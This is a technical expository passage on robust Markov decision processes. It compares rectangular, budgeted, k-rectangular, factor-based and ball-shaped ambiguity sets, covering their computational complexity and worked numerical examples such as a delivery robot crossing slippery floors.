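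Product sets do not make every problem easy. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, studied sets described by linear inequalities. If the sets are sa-rectangular, a fixed policy can be evaluated exactly in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. Deciding whether any policy has a robust return above a given threshold is in NP for sa-rectangular sets, so a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. For s-rectangular sets, Pérez places the threshold question in PSPACE, a class at least as large as NP and possibly much larger. A polynomial-time algorithm for the threshold question would also settle the long-standing open problem of whether parity games, a type of infinite two-player game on a graph, can be solved in polynomial time. If the discount factor is fixed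 in advance, however, robust policy iteration solves the sa-rectangular case in polynomial time.

The hardness result for coupled sets concerns only the hardest problems in a very broad class, and its proof needs a constraint that ties all the states together. The shared-wax set has only one unknown, so an engineer can compute the return at many values of it. Large sets with a helpful shape can be manageable too, like the ball for which Kumar and colleagues compute the worst case directly.

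Another option is to approximate. According to Li and colleagues, the theorem rules out (unless P = NP) algorithms whose running time grows only with the number of correct digits, but not those whose running time grows as a power of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. They give three methods. A randomised search finds the true worst case of a fixed policy but is slow. A faster deterministic method finds it approximately, with an error that scales with their degree of non-rectangularity. The third method, which chooses a policy, needs a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε⁴, so halving the permitted error takes sixteen times as many. It also has to evaluate the worst case of its current policy along the way. Dynamic programming needs about seven more rounds to halve the error at a discount factor of 0.9. For a planner with thousands of states, this difference can easily outweigh the disadvantage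 of a looser bound.

### An error that stays fixed can be learned

The policies discussed so far do not depend on the past. If the model's error stays the same while the agent acts, the agent can learn about it from experience, which can raise the guarantee.

Return to the example with two actions, but suppose that p is either 0 or 1 and nothing in between, as if someone may have swapped two cables. A stationary policy, which treats a state the same way at every visit, can still guarantee only 2.37. Grand-Clément compares it with a policy that tosses a coin on the first attempt and then looks at the result. If the agent reached the good state, it repeats the same action forever, and otherwise it switches to the other action forever. After one attempt it knows p and never fails again. Its return is

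$$\gamma\Big(\frac12+\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\Big)\approx 4.29$$

for both values of p. The ignorance costs only 0.45 of the maximum of 4.74, which is half of the first discounted reward.

This ambiguity set is s-rectangular, since p affects only one state, but it is not convex. If it also contained all the values between 0 and 1, the best guarantee would fall back to 2.37 and learning could not raise it, because the adversary could choose p = ½, where both actions reach the good state half the time. Learning cannot raise the guarantee for any other convex compact s-rectangular set either. No policy can guarantee more than the best policy would earn if the adversary had to announce its model in advance. Against an announced model, a stationary policy does as well as any other, and for these sets a stationary policy can guarantee the same amount even when the adversary chooses its model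 after seeing the policy.

Both policies guarantee a return of 2.37, but the one that learns from its first attempt reaches the good state on later attempts with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is above ½ unless p is exactly ½. If p is 0.9, it returns about 3.60, while tossing a coin every time returns 2.37. A planner that compares only robust returns ranks the two policies equally.

Links between states also help an agent that can learn, even when errors do not cancel. Suppose the agent passes through ten places once each, faces the same choice between two actions in each, and earns 1 point per success without discounting. If a single p, either 0 or 1, governs all ten places, one attempt reveals what to do in the other nine, and the agent can guarantee 9.5 points. In the rectangular hull, each place has its own p, so the agent learns nothing about one place from another and can guarantee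 at most 5 points.

For a policy that always takes action 1, however, the worst case is 0 points whether or not the errors are linked. So when errors are shared, the bound for a fixed policy can be exact while the rectangular planner still greatly underestimates what a learning agent could achieve.

However, a general history-dependent policy needs an instruction for every possible history, and even with two states and two actions there are more than two million histories of ten steps. Convex product sets are appealing partly because planners can ignore the history without lowering the worst-case guarantee.

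### Errors that change while the agent acts

Learning helps only if the error stays the same from step to step. Grand-Clément also considers adversaries that can choose new transition probabilities from the set at every step, and shows that the outcome depends on what they know when they choose. The table gives the best guarantee in the example where p is 0 or 1.

| When the adversary chooses | Ambiguity set that then matters | Best guarantee |
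|---|---|---|
| Once, before the agent starts | The original set | 4.29 |
| At each step, before seeing the state | The original set, with a new member at each step | 2.37 |
| At each step, after seeing the state | The s-rectangular hull | 2.37 |
| At each step, after seeing the state and the action | The sa-rectangular hull | 0 |

If the adversary sees the current state before choosing a model from the uncertainty set, constraints that link errors in different states have no effect. The adversary needs only the transition probabilities for the current state, and it can choose a different model at the next step. A planner that replaces a coupled set with its s-rectangular hull therefore gets the same guarantee as if the world could change in the most harmful way at every step.

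Even an adversary that chooses before seeing the state can sometimes avoid the limits that the links impose. One of Grand-Clément's examples has two states and no decisions, and the agent earns 1 point whenever it stays where it is. The states are linked because both always have the same distribution over next states. If this distribution is fixed, it must sometimes leave the agent in place, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the return cannot fall below 4.99. An adversary that may change the distribution can send the agent to the second state at one step and back to the first at the next, so the agent never stays put and its return is 0. The rectangular hull allows the same alternation with fixed probabilities, so its bound is also 0. In a stable environment, 4.99 is the correct guarantee if the set contains the true probabilities, however little data the model had to learn from. If the environment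 may drift between steps, the link no longer guarantees that return.

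## What is gained by limiting how many errors occur?

One way to restrain an adversary that reacts to each new state is to count the errors it has already caused. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, Mannor and colleagues let the true model differ from the nominal one in only a limited number of places, and the agent plans using the number of errors that may still occur. When errors are rare and unrelated, this can raise the guarantee considerably with little extra computation. The guarantee no longer holds if a single cause produces more errors than the limit allows.

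### A budget of errors

Each state s has nominal transition probabilities $\hat P_s$ and a set $\mathcal{P}_s$ of plausible alternatives. Mannor and colleagues add a budget D, the largest number of states that may deviate:

$$\mathcal{P}_D=\Big\{P\in\times_s\mathcal{P}_s:\ \big|\{s: P_s\neq\hat P_s\}\big|\le D\Big\}$$

Rewards may deviate in the same way. A budget of zero leaves only the nominal model, and a budget equal to the number of states gives back the product set. Any budget in between gives a coupled set, because a deviation in one state leaves less budget for the others. With three states and one uncertain number in each, the product set is a solid block in three dimensions. A budget of 2 keeps only three flat sheets that meet at the nominal model, and a budget of 1 keeps only three line segments. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*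 (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024) traces the idea to Bertsimas and Sim, who used such budgets in robust optimisation.

In the delivery robot example, suppose at most one of the two floors differs from the estimate of 0.2. Driving fast throughout then guarantees 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 50.4 points, and slowing down in the back room guarantees 49.1, so the robot can go back to driving fast. When both floors could differ from the estimate, the best guarantee was 46.0.

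How much an error budget lowers the worst-case loss depends on how evenly the weights are distributed across states. To first order, the loss is a weighted sum of the errors, so an adversary with a budget of D errors places them in the D states with the largest weights. With a hundred equally weighted states and a budget of 13, the worst-case loss is 13% of the worst-case loss over the product set. If only ten states have nonzero weight, the same budget covers all of them and does not lower the worst-case loss.

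Counting deviations also leaves out their size. A model estimated from data is slightly wrong almost everywhere, so under a strict count almost every state deviates. Mannor and colleagues therefore give a version in which each deviation uses up budget in proportion to its size. If the nominal slipperiness is 0.2 and the worst plausible value is 0.3, a floor at 0.25 uses half a unit of budget. This resembles the ball that Kumar and colleagues use, which also limits the total size of the errors but adds up their squares.

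### Committing in advance or reacting

The adversary can use its budget in two ways. In the non-adaptive version, it chooses the deviating states once, before the agent starts, and the agent never learns which they are. In the adaptive version, it decides at each step whether to deviate, and the agent finds out afterwards.

Limiting the number of errors can help much more against a non-adaptive adversary than against an adaptive one. Suppose the agent moves from its starting state to one of two places with equal probability. Each place gives 10 points, or 0 if the model deviates there, and the budget allows one deviation. A non-adaptive adversary has to pick the place in advance, so the expected return is 5. An adaptive adversary can see where the agent arrives before causing the deviation, so the return is 0, the same as with no limit on errors. With a hundred equally likely places, the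 non-adaptive adversary lowers the expected return by only 0.1 points, while the adaptive one still lowers it to 0. A budget on an adaptive adversary helps only when a single run contains many opportunities for error.

The non-adaptive budget limits the number of states with errors, while the adaptive budget limits the number of time steps with errors. If a learned model is wrong about one state and the agent visits that state fifty times, this counts as one deviation under the non-adaptive budget and fifty under the adaptive one. Errors in a model estimated from old data usually persist, so an adaptive budget has to be large enough to cover every visit to a misjudged state.

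The non-adaptive version is the hard one to solve. Mannor and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether some policy guarantees a given return, even if the alternatives in each state form only a line segment. There are about 7 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose 13 deviating states out of 100, and no known efficient method finds the worst choice in every case. Sorting the states by weight finds it only to first order, because a deviation in one state changes how often the agent reaches the others. If only the rewards are uncertain, deviations don't change how often the agent visits each state, and Mannor and colleagues show how to find the best randomised policy in polynomial time.

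Requiring a deterministic policy can lower the guaranteed reward. Wu and colleagues give the example of a choice between two actions when at most one of the two rewards can fail. Tossing a coin guarantees an expected reward of ½, because the adversary has to commit to one failure, but any deterministic choice guarantees 0. They also prove that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with two decision stages and a single reward that may deviate. For that special case, they have a fast algorithm that secures almost a fifth of the best possible guarantee. With uncertain transitions and at most two deviations, it is NP-hard to tell whether any deterministic policy guarantees more than zero, so no fast algorithm can always achieve even a small fixed fraction of the best guarantee unless P = NP.

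### Planning with the remaining budget

The adaptive version is much easier. The agent sees each deviation, so it always knows how many the adversary has left, and everything else about the past is irrelevant. Mannor and colleagues add this number to the state. Let $v_t(s,d)$ be the best total reward that the agent can guarantee from step t onward, when it is in state s and at most d deviations remain. If the adversary holds back, the nominal probabilities $\hat p$ and rewards $\hat r$ apply, d stays the same, and action a is worth

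$$\text{wait}_a=\hat r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{t+1}(s',d)$$

If the adversary deviates now, it picks the worst of the alternatives in a set $\mathcal{U}_s$ and has one deviation fewer for later:

$$\text{strike}_a=\min_{(p,r)\in\mathcal{U}_s}\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{t+1}(s',d-1)\Big]$$

The value after the last step is zero. Working backwards from there, the planner computes, for d ≥ 1,

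$$v_t(s,d)=\max_a\ \min\{\text{wait}_a,\ \text{strike}_a\}$$

When d = 0, only the nominal values remain and the planner solves an ordinary MDP.

An agent makes the same choice on three successive days. The risky action pays 10 points, or 0 if the model deviates that day, and the safe action always pays 6. If the model can deviate every day, the risky action guarantees nothing, so the agent always plays safe and is guaranteed 18 points. The table shows the recursion for the case where the model can deviate on only one day, starting with the last day.

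| Days left | Value with no deviation left | Risky action, one deviation left | Safe action, one deviation left | Best guarantee, one deviation left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 18 | 20 |

Suppose the agent takes the risky action with three days left. If the adversary deviates at once, the agent earns nothing that day but can safely collect 10 points on each of the other two, for a total of 20. If the adversary waits, the agent earns 10 points that day and plays safe from then on, for a total of 22. The worst case is 20 points, two more than playing safe from the start.

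More generally, with n days and a budget of D deviations, the guarantee is the larger of 6n and 10(n − D). Over ten days, a budget of one deviation raises the guarantee from 60 to 90, but a budget of four or more doesn't raise it at all. The budget therefore helps here only if the user can be sure that deviations will occur on fewer than 40% of the days.

The extra computation is modest. The planner solves each state once for every remaining error budget from 0 to D, so the work grows roughly in proportion to D. The agent also needs very little memory, since it tracks only the remaining budget instead of the whole history of the run.

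### From budgets to k-rectangular sets

A budget works because whatever has happened so far, only a few different situations can follow. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2016), in *Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty*, turned this property into a definition. Suppose the agent has learned the true transition probabilities in some group of states $S_0$, and write $P_{S_0}$ for what it has learned. The possibilities that remain for another group $S^*$ are

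$$\mathcal{P}_{S^*}(P_{S_0})=\big\{P_{S^*}:\ \text{some model in }\mathcal{P}\text{ agrees with both }P_{S_0}\text{ and }P_{S^*}\big\}$$

This set is the conditional projection of $\mathcal{P}$ onto $S^*$, and different discoveries may leave different sets. The ambiguity set is k-rectangular if, for every group $S^*$, discoveries about any groups of other states can lead to at most k distinct conditional projections in total. Each projection may contain infinitely many models, since k limits only the number of projections.

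For an s-rectangular set, learning about some states never narrows the possibilities for the others. The conditional projection onto $S^*$ is always the product of the sets $\mathcal{P}_s$ for the states in $S^*$, so k = 1. With a budget of D deviations, only the number of known states that have deviated matters. If $D_0$ of them have, at most $D-D_0$ of the remaining states can. $D-D_0$ is a whole number from 0 to D, so k = D + 1.

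The definition excludes the robot's shared-wax set, where the two slipperiness values add up to 0.4. Each value for the front floor leaves a different value for the back floor, so there are infinitely many conditional projections and no finite k. If each floor's value can only be 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, there are four conditional projections. Before the robot learns anything, the projection contains all three back-floor values. The other three each contain the single value left after the robot learns the front floor's value.

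Grand-Clément explains how to plan with such a set over a finite number of steps. The planner replaces each state s with pairs (s, x), where x is the set of models still possible for the present and future states. If the original problem has |S| states, the new one has at most k|S|. The recursion is

$$v(s,x)=\max_a\ \inf_{P_s\in x_s}\ \sum_{s'}P_s(s'\mid a)\big(r(s,a,s')+v(s',x')\big)$$

Here $x_s$ contains the choices that x still allows in state s, and x′ is what remains of x once the agent has seen the adversary's choice $P_s$. The agent can update x at each step without revisiting earlier observations. Even if the original set is coupled, the adversary's choices are independent across states in the enlarged problem, so dynamic programming works. This is consistent with the theorem of Grand-Clément and colleagues that only s-rectangular sets suit dynamic programming in general, because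 the theorem concerns the original states.

With the three-value version of the shared wax, the recursion gives 56.7 points, compared with 46.0 from the ordinary robust Bellman equation. If the front floor is at 0.3, the back floor must be at 0.1 and is worth 90 points, so driving fast in front returns 0.9 × 0.7 × 90 = 56.7. The other two cases return more, 57.6 and 59.1.

Unions, intersections and products of k-rectangular sets are also k-rectangular for some finite k, but k can grow very quickly. Suppose an engineer has l candidate s-rectangular sets and believes that one of them contains the true model. Each discovery may rule out some of the candidates, leaving up to 2^l − 1 possible combinations. With twenty candidates, there can be more than a million versions of each state.

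### What the agent has to observe

All of this requires the agent to see the adversary's choices. In an ordinary robust MDP, the agent sees only which state comes next, a difference Grand-Clément calls radical. If the robot topples once, it can't tell whether the probability of toppling on that floor is 0.2 or 0.3, since toppling is only one and a half times as likely on the worse floor. An agent that can't recognise deviations doesn't know which pair (s, x) it is in, so it can't follow the computed policy.

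Mannor and colleagues describe two situations in which the assumption is reasonable. In the first, a deviation comes with an outside signal. A helicopter crew planning a route will notice a storm, and an investor will notice a market crash. In the second, the deviation produces outcomes that are almost impossible under the nominal model, such as a shop suddenly receiving far more customers than usual. The agent can then treat every such outcome as a deviation and allow the adversary one or two extra, in case some were bad luck.

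Errors of a learned model are often less obvious. If the risky action in the three-day example yielded 20 points or nothing with equal probability under the nominal model, a day with no points would reveal very little about whether a deviation had occurred. An agent that mistook such a first day for the one permitted deviation would choose the risky action on both remaining days, though the real deviation might still be to come. The agent could still guarantee 20 expected points without detecting deviations, by taking the risky action every day, but it would not know when to switch to the safe action and keep what it had earned.

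The disagreement about whether k-rectangular sets are tractable also stems from different assumptions about what the agent observes. Kumar and colleagues call these sets sparsely studied and cite a result that they are either equivalent to s-rectangular sets or intractable. That result can hold for an agent that sees only states, but an agent that also sees the deviations can use the recursion above.

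Grand-Clément also considers it unclear how to extend k-rectangularity to problems with infinitely many steps. He assumes that the agent visits each state at most once, because otherwise the adversary would have to repeat its earlier choice at every return. A problem with finitely many steps can meet this condition by treating the same place at different steps as different states, but with infinitely many steps this would create infinitely many states.

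Simple budgets extend to an infinite horizon. Mannor and colleagues either cap the total number of deviations over the whole run or discount later ones, so that a deviation at step t uses $\beta^{t-1}$ units for some β below 1. Under discounting with β = 0.9 and a budget of 1, an adversary that waits 22 steps can deviate at every step after that, because those deviations together use only 0.985 units.

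### The budget assumes unrelated errors

Where does the number D come from? Mannor and colleagues list it as an advantage of their model that it needs no information about probability distributions. That is true of the recursion, but anyone who wants a stated level of confidence needs such information to choose D. Their theorem assumes that each state s deviates with probability $\alpha_s$, independently of the others. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of deviating states is then at most

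$$\sum_s\alpha_s+\frac13\ln\frac1\delta\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{18\sum_s\alpha_s}{\ln(1/\delta)}}\right)$$

The leading sum is the expected number of deviations, and the rest is a safety margin. The formula has the form of Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random quantities. Two parallel theorems also assume independence, between time steps in the one for the adaptive version and between the sizes of deviations in the one for partial deviations.

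For 100 states that each deviate with probability 0.05, the expected number of deviations is 5. At 99% confidence the formula gives 13.5, so a budget of 13 is enough, though an exact calculation gives 11. With 10,000 such states the formula gives 569, or 5.7% of them. As the model grows, the planner has to treat a smaller share of states as wrong, and the budget's advantage over a product set increases.

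Now suppose that a single faulty sensor causes all the deviations. Each of the 100 states still deviates with probability 0.05, and the expected number is still 5, but either all of them deviate or none do. The budget of 13 therefore fails 5% of the time, five times as often as the planner intended, and when it fails, 87 more states deviate than it allows. The only budget that gives 99% confidence is 100, which is the same as using the product set.

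Partial sharing can also push errors over the budget of 13. If ten sensors fail independently and each affects ten states, two failures are enough. The errors exceed the budget 8.6% of the time, more often than with a single sensor, but usually by much less. A 99% guarantee then needs a budget of 30.

In the three-day example, the budget policy starts with the risky action. If a shock hits every day, it earns nothing on the first day. Because the budget allows only one deviation, it then takes the risky action twice more and again earns nothing. Its return is 0 against a guarantee of 20, whereas the rectangular policy still returns 18. If each day has an independent one-in-ten chance of a shock, the budget policy falls below 20 in only 2.8% of runs and returns 0 in one run in a thousand. If a single cause hits all three days or none, still with a one-in-ten chance, it returns 0 in one run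 in ten. Its average return is then 19.8, which is still more than 18, so a user who cares only about averages might accept it, but a user who relied on the guarantee could not.

With a fixed budget, each shock means that fewer can follow, so the agent becomes bolder. But if the shocks have a common cause, one is a sign that more are coming, and the agent should become more careful. Mannor and colleagues justify the budget by saying that in practice "the correlation between the parameters of different states is weak", and draw the shocks independently in their inventory simulation.

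The wider class of k-rectangular sets can describe a common cause if the engineer knows about it. For the three days, the set could have just two members, one with no shocks and one with a shock every day. Both are possible before the first day and only one is afterwards, so k = 3. Under the recursion, the agent now takes the safe action on the first day. If no shock occurs, it takes the risky action on the other two days and earns 26. If a shock occurs, it keeps taking the safe action and earns 18. The guarantee is 18, the same as for the rectangular policy, but the agent earns 8 points more when there are no shocks, provided it can notice a shock while acting safely.

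A similar repair works for the ten sensors. Their failures are independent, so the engineer can apply the budget to sensors instead of states and permit three failures, which again gives 99% confidence. The agent then has to remember which sensors have failed, because every state that depends on a failed sensor may deviate. There are 176 possible combinations of up to three failures, whereas a count up to three has only four values. The engineer also has to know which states depend on which sensor.

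## Can the links between errors be modelled directly?

Counting failed sensors instead of misjudged states works because it models the uncertainty at the source of the errors. Other methods go further and derive every transition probability from a few shared unknowns, or place one joint limit on all the errors. Such links raise the guarantee for a fixed policy only if they prevent the worst errors from occurring together. The shared-factor sets that are easiest to compute with do not prevent this.

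### A few factors behind every transition

Suppose the delivery robot starts each day either working or in the workshop. The probability that it is working the next morning is p after a quiet day and q after a busy one. The engineer knows only that p is between 0.8 and 1 and q is between 0.2 and 0.6, but knows exactly how often days are quiet: 80% of the time if the robot starts the day working, and 50% if it starts in the workshop. Its chance of working tomorrow is then 0.8p + 0.2q if it starts today working and 0.5p + 0.5q if it starts in the workshop, so an error in p or q affects both.

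Goyal and Grand-Clément call such a set r-rectangular. It consists of all transition models of the form

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{sa}(i)\,w^{i}(s'),\qquad w^{i}\in\mathcal{W}^{i}$$

The r factors $w^i$ are uncertain probability distributions over next states, and each varies freely within its own set $\mathcal{W}^i$. The weights $u_{sa}(i)$ are known, nonnegative, and add up to 1 for each state-action pair. Joel Goh and coauthors had already used a factor model of patients' changing health to find the worst case of a given treatment policy. Goyal and Grand-Clément added an efficient way to find the best policy. They also showed that any ambiguity set fits the formula if the factors may restrict one another, so the problem is tractable because the factors are assumed not to.

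In the robot example, the chance of working tomorrow ranges from 0.68 to 0.92 if the robot is working today, and from 0.5 to 0.8 if it is in the workshop. On a plot of one chance against the other, the possible pairs form a parallelogram that fills a third of the surrounding rectangle. If the robot earns 10 points on each day it starts out working and the discount factor is 0.9, its lowest possible return from a working start is 65.6, at p = 0.8 and q = 0.2. In the rectangular hull each state has its own p and q, but the adversary still sets them to 0.8 and 0.2 in both states, so the bound is again 65.6.

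### Why the shared factors do not raise the guarantee

This is no coincidence. Grand-Clément proves that whenever rewards do not depend on the next state, every stationary policy has the same worst-case return over a compact r-rectangular set as over its sa-rectangular hull. The adversary then only wants to lower the expected value of the next state, which is

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{sa}(i)\Big[\sum_{s'}w^{i}(s')\,v(s')\Big]$$

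The bracket does not depend on the current state or the action. Since the weights are never negative, making every bracket as small as possible minimises the sum for all state-action pairs at once. A single choice of factors is therefore the worst for every pair, and it belongs to the original set, so the extra models in the hull cannot make the worst case any worse.

The best policy is also the same for both sets and does not need to randomise. Even a policy that learns about the factors from experience cannot guarantee more.

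The same conclusion follows from splitting each day in two. In the morning, known probabilities determine whether the day is quiet or busy. In the evening, the uncertain factor for that kind of day determines where the robot will be tomorrow. If "quiet day" and "busy day" are made states, they are the only ones with uncertain transitions, and the transition probabilities for each vary freely within their own set. The enlarged problem is sa-rectangular, so robust dynamic programming can solve it. Each day now takes two steps, so the discount factor per step is √0.9, or about 0.95.

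Goyal and Grand-Clément presented their model as "significantly less conservative than prior approaches". Grand-Clément and colleagues later concluded that the equivalence "undermines the practical need for non-rectangular models". The links between errors contribute nothing, so any advantage over a rectangular set must come from narrower ranges for the individual transition probabilities.

Narrower ranges can still be useful. If 100 states share one factor and the engineer has 100 observations from each, the engineer can estimate the factor from all 10,000 observations, with a standard error one tenth of what one state's data would give. This gain depends on the states really sharing the factor. Sharing factors also reduces computation. With 100 states, 10 actions and 5 factors, each round of dynamic programming solves 5 small minimisation problems instead of 1,000.

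### Rewards that depend on the next state

The condition on rewards excludes the example with states A and B, in which success has probability p in one and 1 − p in the other. Suppose both states lead to "heads" with the same unknown probability p and otherwise to "tails", and that heads earns 1 point from A while tails earns 1 point from B. A single factor governs both states, but a higher p raises the expected reward from A and lowers it from B. The return is 0.5 for every p, while the hull still gives 0.2.

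Giving "heads from A" and "heads from B" separate states with separate rewards would not restore the condition, because A and B would then lead to different places and one distribution over next states could no longer describe both. The robot's two floors have the same problem, since successfully crossing the front room leads to the back room, and successfully crossing the back room leads to the customer. No r-rectangular set can represent the fact that the floors are equally slippery, although a single number determines how slippery both are.

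If rewards may depend on the next state, evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard even with one factor. Grand-Clément's proof, which he found with ChatGPT, uses a network of points in which lines join some pairs. Finding the size of the largest clique, a group of points in which every pair is joined, is known to be NP-hard. The agent jumps from point to point, and the adversary chooses a single distribution for the next point, which applies wherever the agent is. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each jump unless a line joins the new point to the old one.

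If the adversary spreads the probability evenly over a clique of k points, the agent earns something only when the same point comes up twice in a row, which has probability 1/k. A theorem by Motzkin and Straus implies that the adversary cannot do better than spreading it over the largest clique, so computing the worst case also gives the size of that clique. In the hull, the adversary can pick a neighbour separately for each point, which reduces the reward to zero if every point has one.

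With such rewards, an agent can also gain from learning. Grand-Clément gives a one-factor example with two states and two actions, in which the best stationary policy guarantees −3.33 at a discount factor of 0.9. The agent can guarantee −2.66 if it observes where it lands after its first step and from then on acts as if that state is the more likely one.

### One limit on all the errors

Kumar and colleagues link the errors by bounding their total size with a ball of radius β around the nominal model $\hat P$. This set suits sampling noise, but it cannot represent the constraint that two particular errors are equal or opposite.

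The ball is a union of sa-rectangular boxes, one for each way of dividing the allowance β into radii $b_{sa}$ for the state-action pairs. For each box the worst model was already known to have a simple form, so the worst model in the ball has it too:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-b_{sa}\,k(s')$$

The vector k is positive for next states that lose probability and negative for those that gain it. It is the same for every state and action, so the adversary always moves probability from the same good states to the same bad states and varies only the amount. The worst case in a ball designed for scattered noise therefore looks like a common-cause error.

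Because the change has this form, the loss can be written entirely in terms of the nominal model:

$$\text{loss}=\max_{b,k}\ \frac{\gamma\,\langle k,\hat v\rangle\,\langle \hat d,b\rangle}{1+\gamma\,\langle k,\hat v_b\rangle}$$

The angle brackets denote sums of products. The numerator is the first-order loss, which is the fall in next-state value, $\langle k,\hat v\rangle$, times the total radius along the agent's path, $\langle\hat d,b\rangle$, where $\hat d$ counts discounted visits under the nominal model. The denominator corrects for how the errors also change where the agent goes. It contains $\hat v_b$, the discounted total of the radii the agent would collect from each state onward.

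The robot's nominal chances of working tomorrow are 0.8 if it is working today and 0.65 if it is in the workshop, which give a return of 79.2. If each chance can independently be up to 0.1 too high, the worst-case loss is 10.4 points. If instead the squares of the two errors can add up to at most 0.1², the first-order loss is 8.5 points, and the denominator reduces it to 8.0. The adversary then lowers the first chance by 0.093 and the second by 0.037, because the robot spends more time working than in the workshop.

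The formula leads to an algorithm that guesses a loss λ and corrects the guess. The adversary can cause a loss of λ if some b and k make the numerator at least λ times the denominator. The best k for a given b has a closed form, so computing the resulting function F(λ) requires maximising over b alone. The true loss is greater than λ exactly when F(λ) is greater than λ. Each test halves the interval that contains the true loss, so twenty tests narrow it about a millionfold.

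Each test requires a lot of computation, however. For the squared-error ball, Kumar and colleagues use an eigenvector-based method whose running time grows as the cube of the number of state-action pairs. With 100 states and 10 actions, that is about a billion operations per test, compared with about 100,000 for one ordinary sweep of dynamic programming. The method also finds only an approximate maximum. If it misses the most harmful division of the allowance, the calculated loss is too small and the reported return is above the true worst case. A rectangular hull may give a needlessly low return, but never one above the true worst case.

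Kumar and colleagues also assume that the ball is small enough for all its members to be valid transition models. If the nominal model gives any transition a probability of zero, no ball meets this condition, because some members would make that probability negative. Many models of physical systems contain such zeros, including the model of the two rooms, where the robot cannot reach the customer without crossing the back room.

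### Following the gradient to the worst model

Li and colleagues allow much more general links. They write each transition probability as a constant plus a linear function of uncertain parameters that range over a convex set. The engineer can specify that certain transitions are impossible or that others have equal probabilities. Both of the robot's coupled sets fit this description. With shared wax, for example, the front floor has slipperiness x and the back floor 0.4 − x.

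To find the worst case for a fixed policy, the randomised search starts from some model in the set and calculates which small change in the parameters would lower the return fastest. It takes a step in that direction, adds random noise, and moves to the nearest point in the set if the result lies outside. The noise keeps the search from getting permanently stuck at a model that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst in the set. With enough steps, the expected return of the final model is within ε of the true worst case, but the number of steps this guarantee requires grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The guarantee for a single run is weaker, with a 95% chance that the error is at most 20ε.

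The faster method leaves out the noise. At each step it finds the model in the set that would be worst if the return were a linear function of the model, and moves part of the way towards it. It stops when, under the linear approximation, moving further would barely lower the return.

For the robot driving fast with shared wax, the return is 90(1 − x)(0.6 + x), which is flat at the nominal value x = 0.2 because the effects of small changes in the two floors cancel. A search that starts there stops immediately and gives 57.6, although the true worst case is 56.7, at either end of the range. This overestimate is small, but it is again on the unsafe side.

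Li and colleagues bound the possible error by a multiple of their degree of non-rectangularity, the extra first-order loss that the hull allows. Subtracting this bound from the reported return cannot give a better guarantee than the hull's, because the proof bounds the distance to the worst case over the hull, which is at least as low as the worst case over the original set. In the robot example, the extra first-order loss is 14.4 points. Subtracting it from 57.6 gives 43.2, slightly below the 44.1 that dynamic programming gives for the hull. The fast method can still produce a better estimate of the worst case than the hull does.

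To choose a policy, Li and colleagues alternate between finding a nearly worst model for the current policy and adjusting the policy to do better against that model. They prove that the resulting policy's guarantee is within ε of the best that any stationary policy can achieve. However, each round requires finding the worst case accurately, and only their randomised search can do this for every coupled set, so the total computation can still grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

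### Guarantees for agents that keep learning

Considering only stationary policies excludes agents that infer the true model from what they observe. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, study such agents when the aim is a high long-run average reward per step. The adversary picks one model from the set at the start and cannot change it, and the set can have any shape.

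Their main result concerns regret, the difference between what an agent has earned after T steps and T times the best achievable average under the true model. If expected regret grows more slowly than T for every model in the set, its share per step tends to zero. The agent's average then approaches the best possible one, whichever model is true. Wang and Si prove that any such policy is optimal in the robust sense, and that its guarantee is

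$$\alpha^{*}=\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \max_{\pi}\ \text{average reward of }\pi\text{ under }P$$

For some sets the minimum is approached but never reached. No policy could guarantee more than this minimum, since even an agent that knew the true model could not beat the best average for that model. The minimum fully reflects the links between errors because it is taken over the coupled set itself rather than its hull.

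The agent must be able to recover from its mistakes, however. In Wang and Si's counterexample, an agent chooses once between two actions. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and the other to a state that gives no reward forever. The two candidate models differ only in which action leads to the rewarding state. The best average reward is 1 under both models, but no policy can guarantee more than ½, because the agent finds out which model is true only after it has made its one choice. Learning is possible if, under every model, the agent can travel back and forth between all states except some that it eventually leaves for good, because known learning algorithms then have low enough regret.

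A good long-run average can also hide large early losses. An agent whose regret grows as √T might be 100 points behind after 10,000 steps, only 0.01 per step, but the total shortfall keeps growing. Wang and Si therefore construct a policy that runs in increasingly long periods, each beginning with the best plan for the worst model in the set. The policy keeps testing whether the observed transitions fit that model, and if they don't, it switches to a learning algorithm for the rest of the period. False alarms become rarer over time. Over any length of time, the expected total reward falls short of what the guaranteed average would give by no more than a fixed amount, comparable to the difference in value between the best and worst states.

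The learning algorithm does not need to compute a worst case, which avoids much of the difficulty of coupled sets. But an engineer still has to find the lowest optimal average over the set to know the guarantee in advance or to use the policy that starts from the worst model. In their review of recent work, Wang and Si also mention gradient methods for average rewards with coupled sets, and a polynomial-time method by Kumar and coauthors for balls that limit the sum of absolute errors.

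### Shared physical parameters and lists of models

Wang and Si give the example of patients whose genetic background, demographic characteristics and physiology affect many transitions at once. The effects may be nonlinear, and the uncertainties about different characteristics may be linked. Neither r-rectangular sets nor the linear models of Li and colleagues cover such cases in general. An engineer can instead treat the physical parameters as the unknowns and compute the full transition model from their values. Such a parametric MDP can express any link the engineer can write down, including errors that offset each other.

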